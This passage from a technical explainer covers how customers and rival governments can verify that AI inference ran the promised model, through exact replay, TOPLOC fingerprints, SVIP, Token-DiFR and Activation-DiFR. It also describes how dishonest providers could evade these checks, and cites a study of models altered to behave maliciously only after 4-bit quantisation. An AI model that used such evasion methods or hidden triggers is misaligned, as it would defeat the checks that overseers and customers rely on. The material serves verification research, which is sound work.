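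The tenfold allowance is the weakest part of the calculation, because Cankaya gives no measured speed for the emulator. At Hawkeye's speed, even the smaller check would take about 15,000 M4 Pro processors a day. But a server processor is much faster than an M4 Pro, and neither program has been optimised much. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls the emulator a proof of concept and says that making it faster is an open engineering problem. Until someone does so, replay on a matching GPU is more practical.

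### What exact replay does not yet cover

Cankaya has tested the emulator only on a dense model, meaning one without experts, while most leading models have them. Cankaya read the code for Qwen3's router and found only operations that the emulator already handles, such as matrix products, exponentials and sorting. Extending the emulator to models with experts therefore looks feasible, but vLLM combines the experts' work in a different kernel, which the emulator would have to copy.

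The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips, although published models of AMD's matrix cores would provide a starting point for extending it to AMD chips. Training is harder to replay exactly than inference because some kernels for the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, use atomic additions. Deterministic alternatives exist, and DeepSeek uses them.

The provider has to reveal any custom kernels, as well as the weights and complete input that every re-run needs. A company may consider these its most valuable secrets, but it might still show them to an auditor if the check took place somewhere the information could not leave.

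### Agreements between rival states

Cankaya designed exact replay for such a setting, in which two rival governments agree to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Each is the provider for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Each also suspects the other of wanting to steal its models. Cankaya proposes the following procedure:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash all traffic in and out and send only the hashes to the verifier. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe these devices. The provider keeps the data itself and can no longer change it unnoticed.
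2. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the provider brings the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own data centre.
3. At least three sets of computers repeat the work. Each government trusts one set, and a third party trusts another.
4. The computers compare their results, and only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the system.

Because exact replay produces identical bits, a cheater cannot blame a mismatch on rounding, and the three sets of computers do not disagree with each other. The heavy computation can even run on a chip the verifier does not trust, as long as the chip receives the inputs without the claimed output, which it could otherwise copy.

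Random checks work well for a government that wants to stay in the agreement, because one failed check could expose its cheating. They deter cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from it.

One way to cheat is to add secret requests to a reported batch. With ordinary kernels, the extra requests can change the rounding in the reported ones, and a replay with the reported batch size would then fail to match. Batch-invariant kernels would remove that evidence. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on batch size, the opposite of what Thinking Machines set out to build. But in Cankaya's tests, changing the batch size did not always change the bits, and it did so least often in long prefills. When the bits stay the same, the verifier would need other evidence, such as a comparison of the reported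 work with what the hardware could have done in that time.

A failed check also doesn't show what caused it, since cheating, faulty software and a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can all produce a mismatch. If governments treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse too many, a cheater can blame malfunctions. Cankaya calls for advance tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for agreed steps for disclosing more and more information until the cause is clear. The working paper does not specify those steps.

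*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a scheme for the same purpose that does not require identical bits. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output token, because better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of secret work.

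## Third answer: accept the noise. TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

A customer who buys text from a stranger's GPU needs less certainty than a government inspecting a rival. The customer wants to know whether the promised model ran on the promised prompt at the promised precision, and doesn't care how many other requests shared the batch or how many GPUs shared the model. In Cankaya's tests across two chips, a false batch size could not be distinguished from the noise, but a 4-bit format changed the outputs more than 20 times as much as the change of chip did. A test with a tolerance relies on that gap to accept differences between chips while still detecting a change in precision.

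### Fleets that share no software

The first two answers require the provider and verifier to agree on either one set of kernels or a record detailed enough to copy the provider's setup. Some fleets are too mixed for that. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a project to generate training data on GPUs that anyone could contribute without asking permission, from a consumer RTX 4090 to a cluster of AMD's MI300X chips. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs took part, including those in 49 machines with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, as well as many consumer cards of two generations.

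Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact comparison is simpler when provider and verifier use the same hardware and software. But they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real services use different inference programs, custom kernels and several types of GPU, and because customers may want to compare providers that share none of these.

A verifier can set a tolerance by running the model on every setup it is willing to accept and measuring how far the results spread. Choosing those setups takes judgement, since one unusual implementation can widen the tolerance for everybody. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues found that an honest run of the Hugging Face program differed from their reference about as much as a run with a deliberately compressed key-value cache. They left the Hugging Face program out of their main definition of honest noise,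 and they say such decisions are up to the user.

### Why the largest values survive

Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC at Prime Intellect and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It compares activations from the model's last layer, using only the largest entries because adding numbers in a different order changes these least relative to their size.

Rounding errors grow with a sum's running total, which can be much larger than the final result. Suppose that reordering shifts each entry of an activation by up to 0.01. An entry of 8 usually rounds to the same bf16 value or the next one, because neighbouring values at that size are 0.0625 apart. An entry of 0.02, left over after large positive and negative terms have cancelled, could fall to 0.01, which halves it and changes its exponent. A test that compared every entry would mostly be comparing small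 numbers, which often differ between honest machines.

Large entries also tend to affect the output more, since each logit is a weighted sum of the final activation's entries. A provider who alters the model enough to change its answers will probably change some of these large entries.

Ong and colleagues describe TOPLOC as a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike ordinary hashing, summarises data in a way that preserves evidence of similarity between inputs. They call each summary a "proof", but it is a fingerprint used for comparison, not a mathematical proof.

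### Making a fingerprint

The provider makes one fingerprint for every 32 new tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 activations of 4,096 entries each give 131,072 values. The provider indexes these values as one list and picks the 128 largest, about one in a thousand.

TOPLOC stores the 128 values as a polynomial that returns the right value at each position, so it doesn't need to send the positions. This halves the size of the fingerprint. Sending the positions and values directly would take 528 bytes, because each position in the full list of activations takes 17 bits and each bf16 value takes 16.

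Suppose the provider keeps only three values, at positions 1, 12 and 24, with codes 4, 0 and 3.

1. The provider looks for a modulus, a number to divide the positions by, that leaves a different remainder for each. Dividing by 4 won't do, because 12 and 24 both leave 0. Dividing by 5 leaves 1, 2 and 4.
2. It finds the polynomial that passes through the points (1, 4), (2, 0) and (4, 3). All the arithmetic is modulo 7, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. This keeps the coefficients whole and small, where ordinary arithmetic could give fractions.
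3. The answer is

$$p(x) = 3x^2 + x \pmod 7$$

At the three remainders, the polynomial equals 4, 14 and 52, which leave 4, 0 and 3 when divided by 7. The fingerprint consists of the modulus 5 and the polynomial's coefficients 3, 1 and 0.

At full size, the codes are the 16 bits of each bf16 value. A polynomial through 128 points needs 128 coefficients. Each takes two bytes, and so does the modulus:

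$$128 \times 2 + 2 = 258 \text{ bytes}$$

That is about 8 bytes per token. Sending all 131,072 activation entries at two bytes each would take 262,144 bytes, roughly a thousand times as much.

Ong and colleagues' software library includes a worked example that uses the four largest values instead of 128. Its fingerprints are 10 bytes long, as the same calculation predicts, and all of them begin with the modulus 65,497, near the top of the two-byte range. If the 128 positions in a full-size fingerprint were random, dividing them by this modulus would leave 128 different remainders about 94% of the time. If any two remainders match, the provider has to find another modulus. The example also makes one fingerprint for the whole prompt, though the user can skip this step.

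The provider does little extra work. Fitting a polynomial through 128 points takes tens of thousands of operations on small whole numbers, while generating 32 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 500 billion operations.

### Checking a fingerprint

The verifier needs the model's weights, the prompt, the finished text and the fingerprints. It then does the following:

1. It runs the prompt and text through its own copy of the model in a single prefill pass, which gives the last layer's activations for every token.
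2. For each group of 32 tokens, it finds its own 128 largest values and divides their positions by the modulus in the fingerprint to get the remainders.
3. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at each remainder. The result is the value that the provider should have had at that position.
4. It compares the exponents of the two values and counts how many of the 128 pairs differ.
5. For pairs with the same exponent, it takes the difference between the mantissas, counted in spacings, and works out the mean and the median.
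6. It rejects the output if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference is above 10, or if the median is above 8.

The verifier can't simply compare the coefficients with its own. In the small example, if the code at position 24 had been 4 instead of 3, the polynomial would have been 2x² + 4x + 5, so a difference of one step in one value changes all three coefficients. But if the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at that position, it still gets 3, which it can recognise as close to 4.

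Exponents and mantissas measure different kinds of disagreement, and the mantissa shows small discrepancies between numbers of similar size. The library's example multiplies every activation by 1.01 before the check. All the exponents still match, and the mean mantissa difference is between 1 and 2, as expected, because 1% of a bf16 number is 1.3 to 2.6 times the spacing between adjacent values. A mean difference of 10 corresponds to a difference of roughly 4 to 8% in the values. Two unrelated mantissas would differ by about 43 on average.

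The exponent count mostly shows whether the two machines picked the same positions. Honest machines sometimes pick different ones, because the 128th largest value is often only slightly larger than the 129th, and a rounding error can swap them. Suppose the verifier in the small example finds a large value at position 23 instead of 24. Dividing 23 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, and the polynomial equals 2 at 3, but this number is meaningless because the provider never stored a value for position 23.

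At full size, such a meaningless result could be almost any 16-bit code. It has the right exponent about one time in 256, so nearly every position the provider left out counts as a mismatch. Occasionally a wrong position leaves the same remainder as a stored one, as 19 and 24 do when divided by 5, and the verifier gets the stored position's value. With 128 stored positions and a modulus near 65,000, this happens to about one wrong position in 500, which is too rare to affect the outcome.

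Two nearly equal values can also have different exponents if they lie on opposite sides of a power of two. In bf16, 7.96875 and 8 are neighbours, but the test counts them as a mismatch. The test must therefore allow an honest provider some differences in exponents as well as mantissas. A provider who sent random bytes would still fail by a wide margin, because they would match the verifier at perhaps one position or none.

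### GPUs, kernels, prompts and precision

Ong and colleagues tested whether the thresholds separate honest outputs from altered ones. For the honest cases, they changed only the GPU type or the attention kernel between generation and checking. In the worst case, 28 of the 128 exponents differed.

TOPLOC then tests a provider that generates text with an altered prompt while the verifier uses the original one. This is a demanding test because both run the same weights and the verifier reads the provider's own text, so only the earlier context differs. The lowest mismatch count in these tests was 67, so up to 61 exponents still matched despite the change.

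A threshold of 38 lies between the two results, closer to the honest one. Any threshold from 28 to 66 would have classified these cases correctly, which leaves some room for honest setups noisier than those tested.

The test also rejected outputs from models other than the one the provider claimed to run, and it distinguished fp32 from bf16. The mantissas help detect differences in precision because the larger rounding error of bf16 accumulates over the layers, even when most of the large values stay in the same places.

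### What "100% accuracy" covers

Ong and colleagues report in the published abstract that TOPLOC detected changes to models, prompts or precision with 100% accuracy in their "empirical evaluations". The test never rejected an honest output or accepted an altered one in these experiments, but another model, chip or kind of cheating could give a different result.

The precision result is the easiest to misread, because the fp32 experiment does not cover running the model with 8 or 4 bits, the change that would save a dishonest provider the most money without replacing it. A provider who sells a 16-bit model has little reason to run it in fp32, but Erdil estimates that 8-bit weights nearly halve the cost. Ong and colleagues warn that the margin between fp8 and bf16 is small.

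Karvonen and colleagues are more critical, writing that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect small departures such as quantisation. But their own experiments suggest that the problem is the thresholds, not the fingerprints. When they trained a separate classifier on TOPLOC's measurements for each model and each kind of change, they could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from relatively few tokens. Each classifier had the advantage of training on examples of the change it had to detect. A verifier could prepare for common formats in the same way, but not for every possible alteration. Karvonen and colleagues also propose their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which needs fewer bytes for the same accuracy.

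Ong and colleagues name two further limits. The first is that a provider's fine-tuning may change the model's weights so slightly that the largest activations stay within the tolerance. Such a small change can still matter, since a little extra training might be enough to make a model recommend a certain product.

The other limit is that a customer could search for unstable prompts, which make honest machines disagree more than usual, and then use the failed checks to accuse an honest provider or avoid paying. Honest machines produced at most 28 mismatches in the experiments, but the prompts were not chosen to cause disagreement, so that result does not rule out such an attack.

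TOPLOC also does not check how the tokens were chosen, so a provider can pass by computing correct activations for text that came from somewhere else. Prime Intellect acknowledged this gap and added a sampling check in a second version.

### Four million samples on mixed hardware

The second version ran throughout the SYNTHETIC-2 project. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 are too large for one GPU, so several contributors each ran a few layers on their own machines and sent the activations to the next. If the final activations passed the check, everyone in the group received credit. If they failed, the verifier repeated the work one stage at a time, found the first faulty machine and withdrew its reward, a penalty known as slashing.

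Prime Intellect reports 37 slashes in four million samples and calculates a false positive rate of 0.000925% by treating every slash as a mistake. The true rate would be lower if some of the 37 contributors had cheated. Either way, the tolerance was wide enough for a very mixed set of GPUs, on a far larger scale than a laboratory test.

The same figure is not evidence that the test catches cheats, because a test that accepted everything would have no false positives. Prime Intellect gives no count of cheating attempts, and without planted examples of altered models, nobody can tell how many attempts went undetected.

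### SVIP: a check without the large model

TOPLOC's verifier has to run the whole model, which a customer without a powerful GPU cannot do. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training small neural networks to recognise one particular model's activations, so the customer runs only those networks.

SVIP adds a third party, a platform that brings customers and providers together. The platform prepares the check for each model, and the protocol then works as follows:

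1. The platform gives the customer a secret $s$, a string of 48 bits, and gives the provider only an encoded version of it.
2. The provider runs the model on the prompt $x$. It feeds the last layer's activations and the encoded secret into a small network, which compresses them to a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers, and sends this to the customer.
3. The customer feeds $z$ into a second small network, $f$, which turns it into 128 numbers.
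4. The customer feeds the prompt and the secret into a third network, $y$, which also gives 128 numbers.
5. The customer accepts if the two results are close enough:

$$\lVert f(z) - y(x, s) \rVert_2 < \eta$$

The platform trains the first two networks on activations from the promised model, so that the two results agree for that model and usually disagree for others. Sun and colleagues set the tolerance $\eta$ so that 95% of honest runs pass.

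The secret is necessary because the provider could otherwise work out the expected answer and search for a vector that produces it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a version of the protocol without secrets.

Even with secrets, a provider can learn to cheat by collecting examples. It can train an adapter, a small network that makes a cheap model's activations resemble the expensive model's. For Llama-2-13B, this worked less than half the time when the provider had seen at most 400 prompts with the same secret. The platform therefore has to change secrets every few hundred prompts. A provider could also pose as a customer and collect secrets and their encoded versions to learn how to decode them. With 200,000 pairs, it recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues recommend retraining the networks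 at that point, which takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU. By their estimate, one round of training lasts for 80 to 120 million prompts.

The tests compared five models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. Between 3.0 and 4.4% of honest answers failed the check, and at most 2.4% of substitutions passed. (The SVIP and TOPLOC papers both treat acceptance as the "positive" result, so a false positive in their tables is a cheat that passes.) An error rate of 4% is too high for judging a provider on one answer, but if both rates are below 5% and the errors are independent, 30 answers are enough to bring the chance of a wrong verdict below one in 100,000.

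These tests concern the crudest fraud, replacing a large model with a much smaller one. SVIP also compresses activations from the prompt alone, so a provider could run the promised model on the prompt, return a correct vector, and let a smaller model write the answer. The provider would still have to run prefill on the promised model but would save most of the computation needed to decode a long reply. TOPLOC's fingerprints cover the generated tokens, so a provider trying this would at least have to run the promised model over the finished text as well.

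### What each check costs

For each method, the table shows what the provider sends for a 512-token answer and what the verifier must do with it. The sizes for raw activations and TOPLOC are for Llama 3.1 8B. SVIP's size is the same for any answer length, and its running time is for Llama-2-13B.

| Method | Data sent | Verifier's work per answer | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All last-layer activations | 4.2 MB | one prefill pass through the full model | none |
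| TOPLOC | 4.1 KB | one prefill pass through the full model | none with the standard thresholds |
| SVIP | about 4 KB | two small networks, 5.6 milliseconds | training the small networks |

At this length, TOPLOC and SVIP send about the same amount of data. TOPLOC sends less than SVIP for shorter answers and more for longer ones, but an ordinary connection can handle either amount. Sending every activation would be expensive for a service with millions of users, and a verifier would still need a tolerance to compare them. SVIP takes the provider 1.7 milliseconds per prompt, whereas zkLLM, which produces mathematical proofs, takes 803 seconds for the same model.

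Most of the work in TOPLOC verification is therefore the verifier's prefill pass. Ong and colleagues say checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference. In the SYNTHETIC-2 run, a typical check took 25 times less work than repeating the inference. Erdil's estimates imply a saving of only three to five times for well-run services. The difference is probably because generation is less efficient when a model is spread over volunteers' machines. The saving would be smaller for a provider with large batches and fast links between its GPUs.

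## Comparing tokens under a shared random seed, and randomly projected activations

A valid TOPLOC fingerprint shows that a text is consistent with the promised model, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues make this their main criticism of activation fingerprints, and Ong and colleagues concede that a provider could write the answer with a small model and use the large one only for prefill.

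In reply, Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a provider has most to gain from cheating on the forward pass, which accounts for nearly all the computation in inference. But a provider that generates text with a cheaper model must still run the promised model's forward pass to make a valid fingerprint, so it does not avoid that computation.

This reply overstates the cost, because one prefill pass is much cheaper than decoding. Erdil's estimates of both costs imply that a provider that generated text with a 4-bit model and computed the fingerprints with the 16-bit one would save between a third and almost half of the cost of running the 16-bit model honestly, minus the cost of keeping both models in memory.

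Song calls this trick laundering and points out that it is close to speculative decoding, a legitimate technique. There, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, replacing any that break its sampling rule. If every token in the final text obeys the large model's rule, the provider has done nothing wrong. A verifier therefore has to check the choice of tokens as well as the activations. The sampling check in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) does so without a shared seed, by testing whether the text contains too many tokens that have almost no probability under the large model.

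### Token-DiFR

With a shared seed, the verifier can check each choice much more closely. Both parties then add the same random numbers to their logits, so only numerical noise can make two honest machines choose differently. Karvonen and colleagues base their method, Token-DiFR, on this fact. DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". The method works as follows:

1. The provider generates text with an agreed seed and returns it. It sends no fingerprint.
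2. The verifier runs the prompt and the text through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass, which gives the logits at every position.
3. At each position, the verifier applies the agreed filters. Top-k keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$.
4. The verifier adds the seeded random numbers to the remaining logits and finds its own choice, $\hat t$.
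5. It subtracts the total for the provider's token, $t^*$, from the total for its own choice:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If both parties chose the same token, the gap $\delta$ is zero. Otherwise it measures how far the provider's logits would have to differ from the verifier's to explain the provider's choice.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.10 for token A and 2.09 for token B, so it chooses A. On the provider's chip, rounding raises B's total by 0.02 to 2.11, and the provider chooses B. The verifier's totals for the two tokens differ by only 0.01, which rounding can easily explain. Now suppose the provider used a different seed, and its random numbers favoured token C. With the verifier's random numbers, C's total is 0.30. That is 1.80 below A's total, a much larger gap than rounding normally causes.

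A wrong seed leaves most tokens unchanged, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the others and the random numbers make no difference. In the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of tokens still matched under a wrong seed, but where they differed, the gap averaged about 2. The table shows how different faults affected this model's tokens. The last column counts tokens that the verifier's filters would have excluded, and the gaps leave those tokens out.

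| Provider's setup | Tokens that matched | Gap exceeded by one token in 1,000 | Tokens outside the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As promised | 99% | 0.12 | 0.04% |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 97% | 1.11 | 0.29% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 2.69 | 0.92% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.30 | 0.85% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 8.02 | 0.04% |

The 8-bit cache and the higher temperature have the same match rate, but the cache produces larger gaps, while the higher temperature mostly produces tokens outside the filters. A verifier who only counted matches would miss this difference, and Karvonen and colleagues found that counting matches makes a worse test.

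### Clipping, averaging and calibration

A single token is rarely conclusive, since even a 4-bit model usually picks the same token as the original. The verifier therefore averages the gaps over a batch of tokens, which may come from many answers.

Tokens outside the filters have an infinite gap, so even one would make this average infinite. Honest runs also contain a few of these tokens, about four in 10,000 for Llama. The verifier therefore clips the gaps, replacing any that exceed a chosen maximum with that maximum. It sets the maximum from honest runs, for example at the value that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds.

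The best maximum depends on the fault. Quantisation causes many moderate gaps, and a low maximum keeps a few extreme ones from obscuring them, but a rare bug causes only a few large gaps, so a low maximum would remove most of the evidence. In some of the experiments, a well-chosen maximum cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on a simulated bug that made the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top few. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average failed to detect the bug when the sampler picked from the top two. After they set all but the very largest gaps to zero, the test detected it reliably from 10,000 tokens. They recommend computing several such averages side by side, which takes little extra computation once the verifier has the logits.

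The verifier also needs a threshold for the average. It can run the promised setup on hardware it trusts, measure the average for many honest batches, and flag a provider whose average is too high. More simply, it can choose the worst fault it would accept, such as an 8-bit key-value cache, run the model with that fault, and use the resulting average as the threshold.

Calibration runs must use the precision that the provider promised, because a verifier who calibrates on a 16-bit model will wrongly flag a provider that openly sells the 4-bit version. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR to models that an attacker had altered to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantisation to 4 bits. With a full-precision reference, the test flagged honest 4-bit models as well as the altered ones. With a 4-bit reference, it flagged every altered model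 and no honest one. The experiment covered three small models and two 4-bit formats.

### How many tokens a verifier needs

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in nine configurations:

- The reference configuration ran in vLLM on one H200 with 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed seed.
- Four honest variants changed the GPU to an A100, split the model over four GPUs, did both, or replaced vLLM with the Hugging Face program.
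- Four faulty variants used an 8-bit key-value cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1 or a wrong seed.

Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, for a maximum of about a million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that maximum as the total for each configuration, but their results tables list between 380,000 and 810,000 tokens.

The match rate between honest parties fell below 98% in some setups. It was about 99% for the two 8-billion-parameter models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 97% when the provider used a single A100 and 95% when the provider used the Hugging Face program.

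Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty batches a test catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly flags. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The ordinary AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones no verifier would use because they would flag half of all honest providers. AUC at a 1% false positive rate uses only the part of the curve where the test flags at most 1% of honest batches, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. The table gives both figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

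| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC at 1% | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main result, that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. When restricted to false positive rates from zero to 1%, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977. With the usual rescaling, this means that the test catches about 95% of faulty batches on average over that range. At 100 tokens it catches only about 58%, although the ordinary AUC is still high at 0.978.

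A wrong seed was easier to detect, with a stricter AUC of 0.998 from 100 tokens. For this model, Token-DiFR's ordinary average could not reliably detect the temperature change even from 10,000 tokens when the honest runs came from several GPU setups, but it could when the provider and verifier used the same setup.

These sample sizes are small for a commercial service. At a few dollars per million tokens, 10,000 tokens cost a few cents. But a result based on 10,000 tokens applies to the whole batch, not to any single answer in it.

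### Cross-entropy

A verifier without the seed can instead measure how likely the provider's text is under the promised model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier's model gives each token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t^*_i)$$

A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.61. A damaged model tends to produce tokens to which the original model assigns lower probabilities, so its text has a higher cross-entropy. For Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy averaged 0.38 for text from the original model and 0.40 for text from the 4-bit version.

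That difference is small compared with the variation between texts. Even from an honest provider, a list of random numbers has a much higher cross-entropy than a list of consecutive numbers, which is very predictable. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs about five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantisation.

A dishonest provider can also manipulate cross-entropy, because many different texts have the same average probability and lowering the temperature makes a model pick likely tokens more often. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.89, its cross-entropy fell to 0.37, just below the honest value. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. Lowering the temperature raised the average gap slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06, because the provider now departed from the promised setup in both quantization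 and temperature.

The paper illustrates this attack with Llama 3.1 8B, where cross-entropy detected it little better than guessing. The lower temperature reduced the 4-bit model's cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.46, well below the honest value of 0.51. The classifiers treated only unusually high values as suspicious, so a verifier who also flagged unusually low ones might have caught the attack.

Cross-entropy is still useful when the parties cannot share a seed. It also detected the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR's ordinary average missed, because a higher temperature raises the share of unlikely tokens.

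### Agreeing on a seed and a sampler

At temperature zero, there are no random numbers to share. The verifier only checks whether each token had the highest logit, so a customer can test any provider of an open model without the provider's help. But a provider could run the promised model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed for each request. vLLM lets a customer supply one. If the provider stores the seed with the text, the verifier can later check any logged request, and the provider doesn't need to know in advance which requests will be checked.

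A provider should not pick the seed alone, because it could generate many answers with different seeds and return the one it liked best, which would pass the check. In Song's system, the customer and the provider each contribute a random number, but Song says this does not prevent the provider from trying repeatedly with new numbers of its own. In *Sable* (2026), another system for proving inference, the verifier recomputes the seed.

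The verifier must also know how the provider turns random numbers into tokens. Some programs, including Hugging Face's, use inverse transform sampling. The program lines up the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. The verifier can then measure how close the random number came to the stretch for the provider's token. For more complicated samplers, the verifier can add small random errors to its logits 1,000 times, run the provider's sampler each time, and count how often the provider's token comes up. Karvonen and colleagues would prefer providers to agree on a standard sampler. Sampling code is typically a few dozen lines long and has little effect on speed.

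Speculative decoding is the main gap in the evidence. In the common version, each token is either a small model's draft token that the large model accepted, a replacement the large model drew after rejecting a draft token, or an extra token it added after accepting a whole draft. Each case uses the random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record which case applied to each token and that the verifier run both models over the text, but they have not tested this. They report that speculative decoding often makes generation two to three times faster, so providers have good reason to use it.

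### Activation-DiFR

Token-DiFR needs many tokens because a matching token is almost no evidence either way. Activations carry more information, since a damaged model changes them at every position, even where it picks the same token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also propose a fingerprint of their own, Activation-DiFR:

1. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, with $k$ rows and $D$ columns. $D$ is the number of entries in an activation (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and $k$ is much smaller, such as 8 or 32. The rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.
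2. The provider multiplies its activation $a$ by the matrix and sends the resulting $k$ numbers, $f = Pa$.
3. The verifier computes its own activation $\hat a$ in a prefill pass and multiplies it by the same matrix to get $\hat f = P\hat a$.
4. The verifier calculates the distance between the two results:

$$d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2 = \lVert P(a - \hat a) \rVert_2$$

The seed for the matrix has nothing to do with sampling, so the method works even if the provider keeps its sampling seed secret.

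The distance between the short vectors is a good guide to the distance between the full activations. Imagine measuring the difference $a - \hat a$ along $D$ perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these measurements add up to the square of its full length. If the directions are random, none is special, so each accounts on average for $1/D$ of the total. Keeping $k$ of them gives

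$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(a-\hat a)\rVert_2^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2$$

With 32 directions out of 4,096, the expected value of $d^2$ is 1/128 of the full squared distance. The verifier could multiply $d$ by the square root of 128, about 11.3, to estimate the full distance. This estimate would typically be off by about 12%, compared with about 25% if only 8 directions were used. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, gives a precise version of this result for many vectors at once. The number of directions needed depends on the accuracy required and, weakly, on the number of vectors, but not on how many entries each vector has.

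Every number in a random projection mixes all the entries. Sending 32 of the original entries instead would be riskier, because a fault might mainly affect the other 4,064.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 at a 1% false positive rate. With four tokens, both figures were 1.000. For the 8-bit cache, eight tokens with fingerprints gave the same AUC at a 1% false positive rate (0.93) as 3,000 tokens without them. Because fingerprints require so few tokens, they make it possible to judge a single short answer.

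The ordinary AUC can be misleading. Activation-DiFR cannot detect a wrong sampling seed, since the seed does not affect the activations for a given text. Yet the ordinary AUC for a wrong seed was 0.85 from a single token, while the stricter figure was 0.51, about the same as guessing. This is likely because the honest runs came from several hardware setups and the wrong-seed runs from only one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a classifier can pick up such differences.

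They also compared how much data Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC need to detect an 8-bit cache, varying how many numbers each fingerprint contained and how many tokens had one. The table gives the fewest bytes per token that achieved an AUC of 0.999 at a 1% false positive rate. It counts one byte per number, so sending 16-bit numbers would double the sizes.

| Model | Provider's GPU | Verifier's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
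|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Karvonen and colleagues summarise the saving as 25 to 75%, but it was sometimes larger with different GPUs, reaching 86% for an AUC of 0.99. When the GPUs match, the difference matters little in practice, because both methods need less than one byte per token.

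TOPLOC's figures in this comparison come from the trained classifiers mentioned earlier, not from its fixed thresholds.

Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR does not show which model generated the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running both of their methods for the most demanding uses. The verifier needs only one prefill pass, which produces both the activations and the logits. Laundering a small model's draft is then no longer worthwhile, because the provider has to replace every token that the large model would not have chosen under the agreed seed, and the result is the output it promised.

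## Fourth answer: proofs and attested hardware in place of a re-run

Customers cannot re-run a closed model because the provider keeps the weights and hidden instructions secret, and many customers also lack a fast GPU. A mathematical proof or a signed statement from the chip can give them evidence without a re-run. The developer may also want to protect its customers from third parties. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that swaps in another model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user.

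### How a proof of inference works

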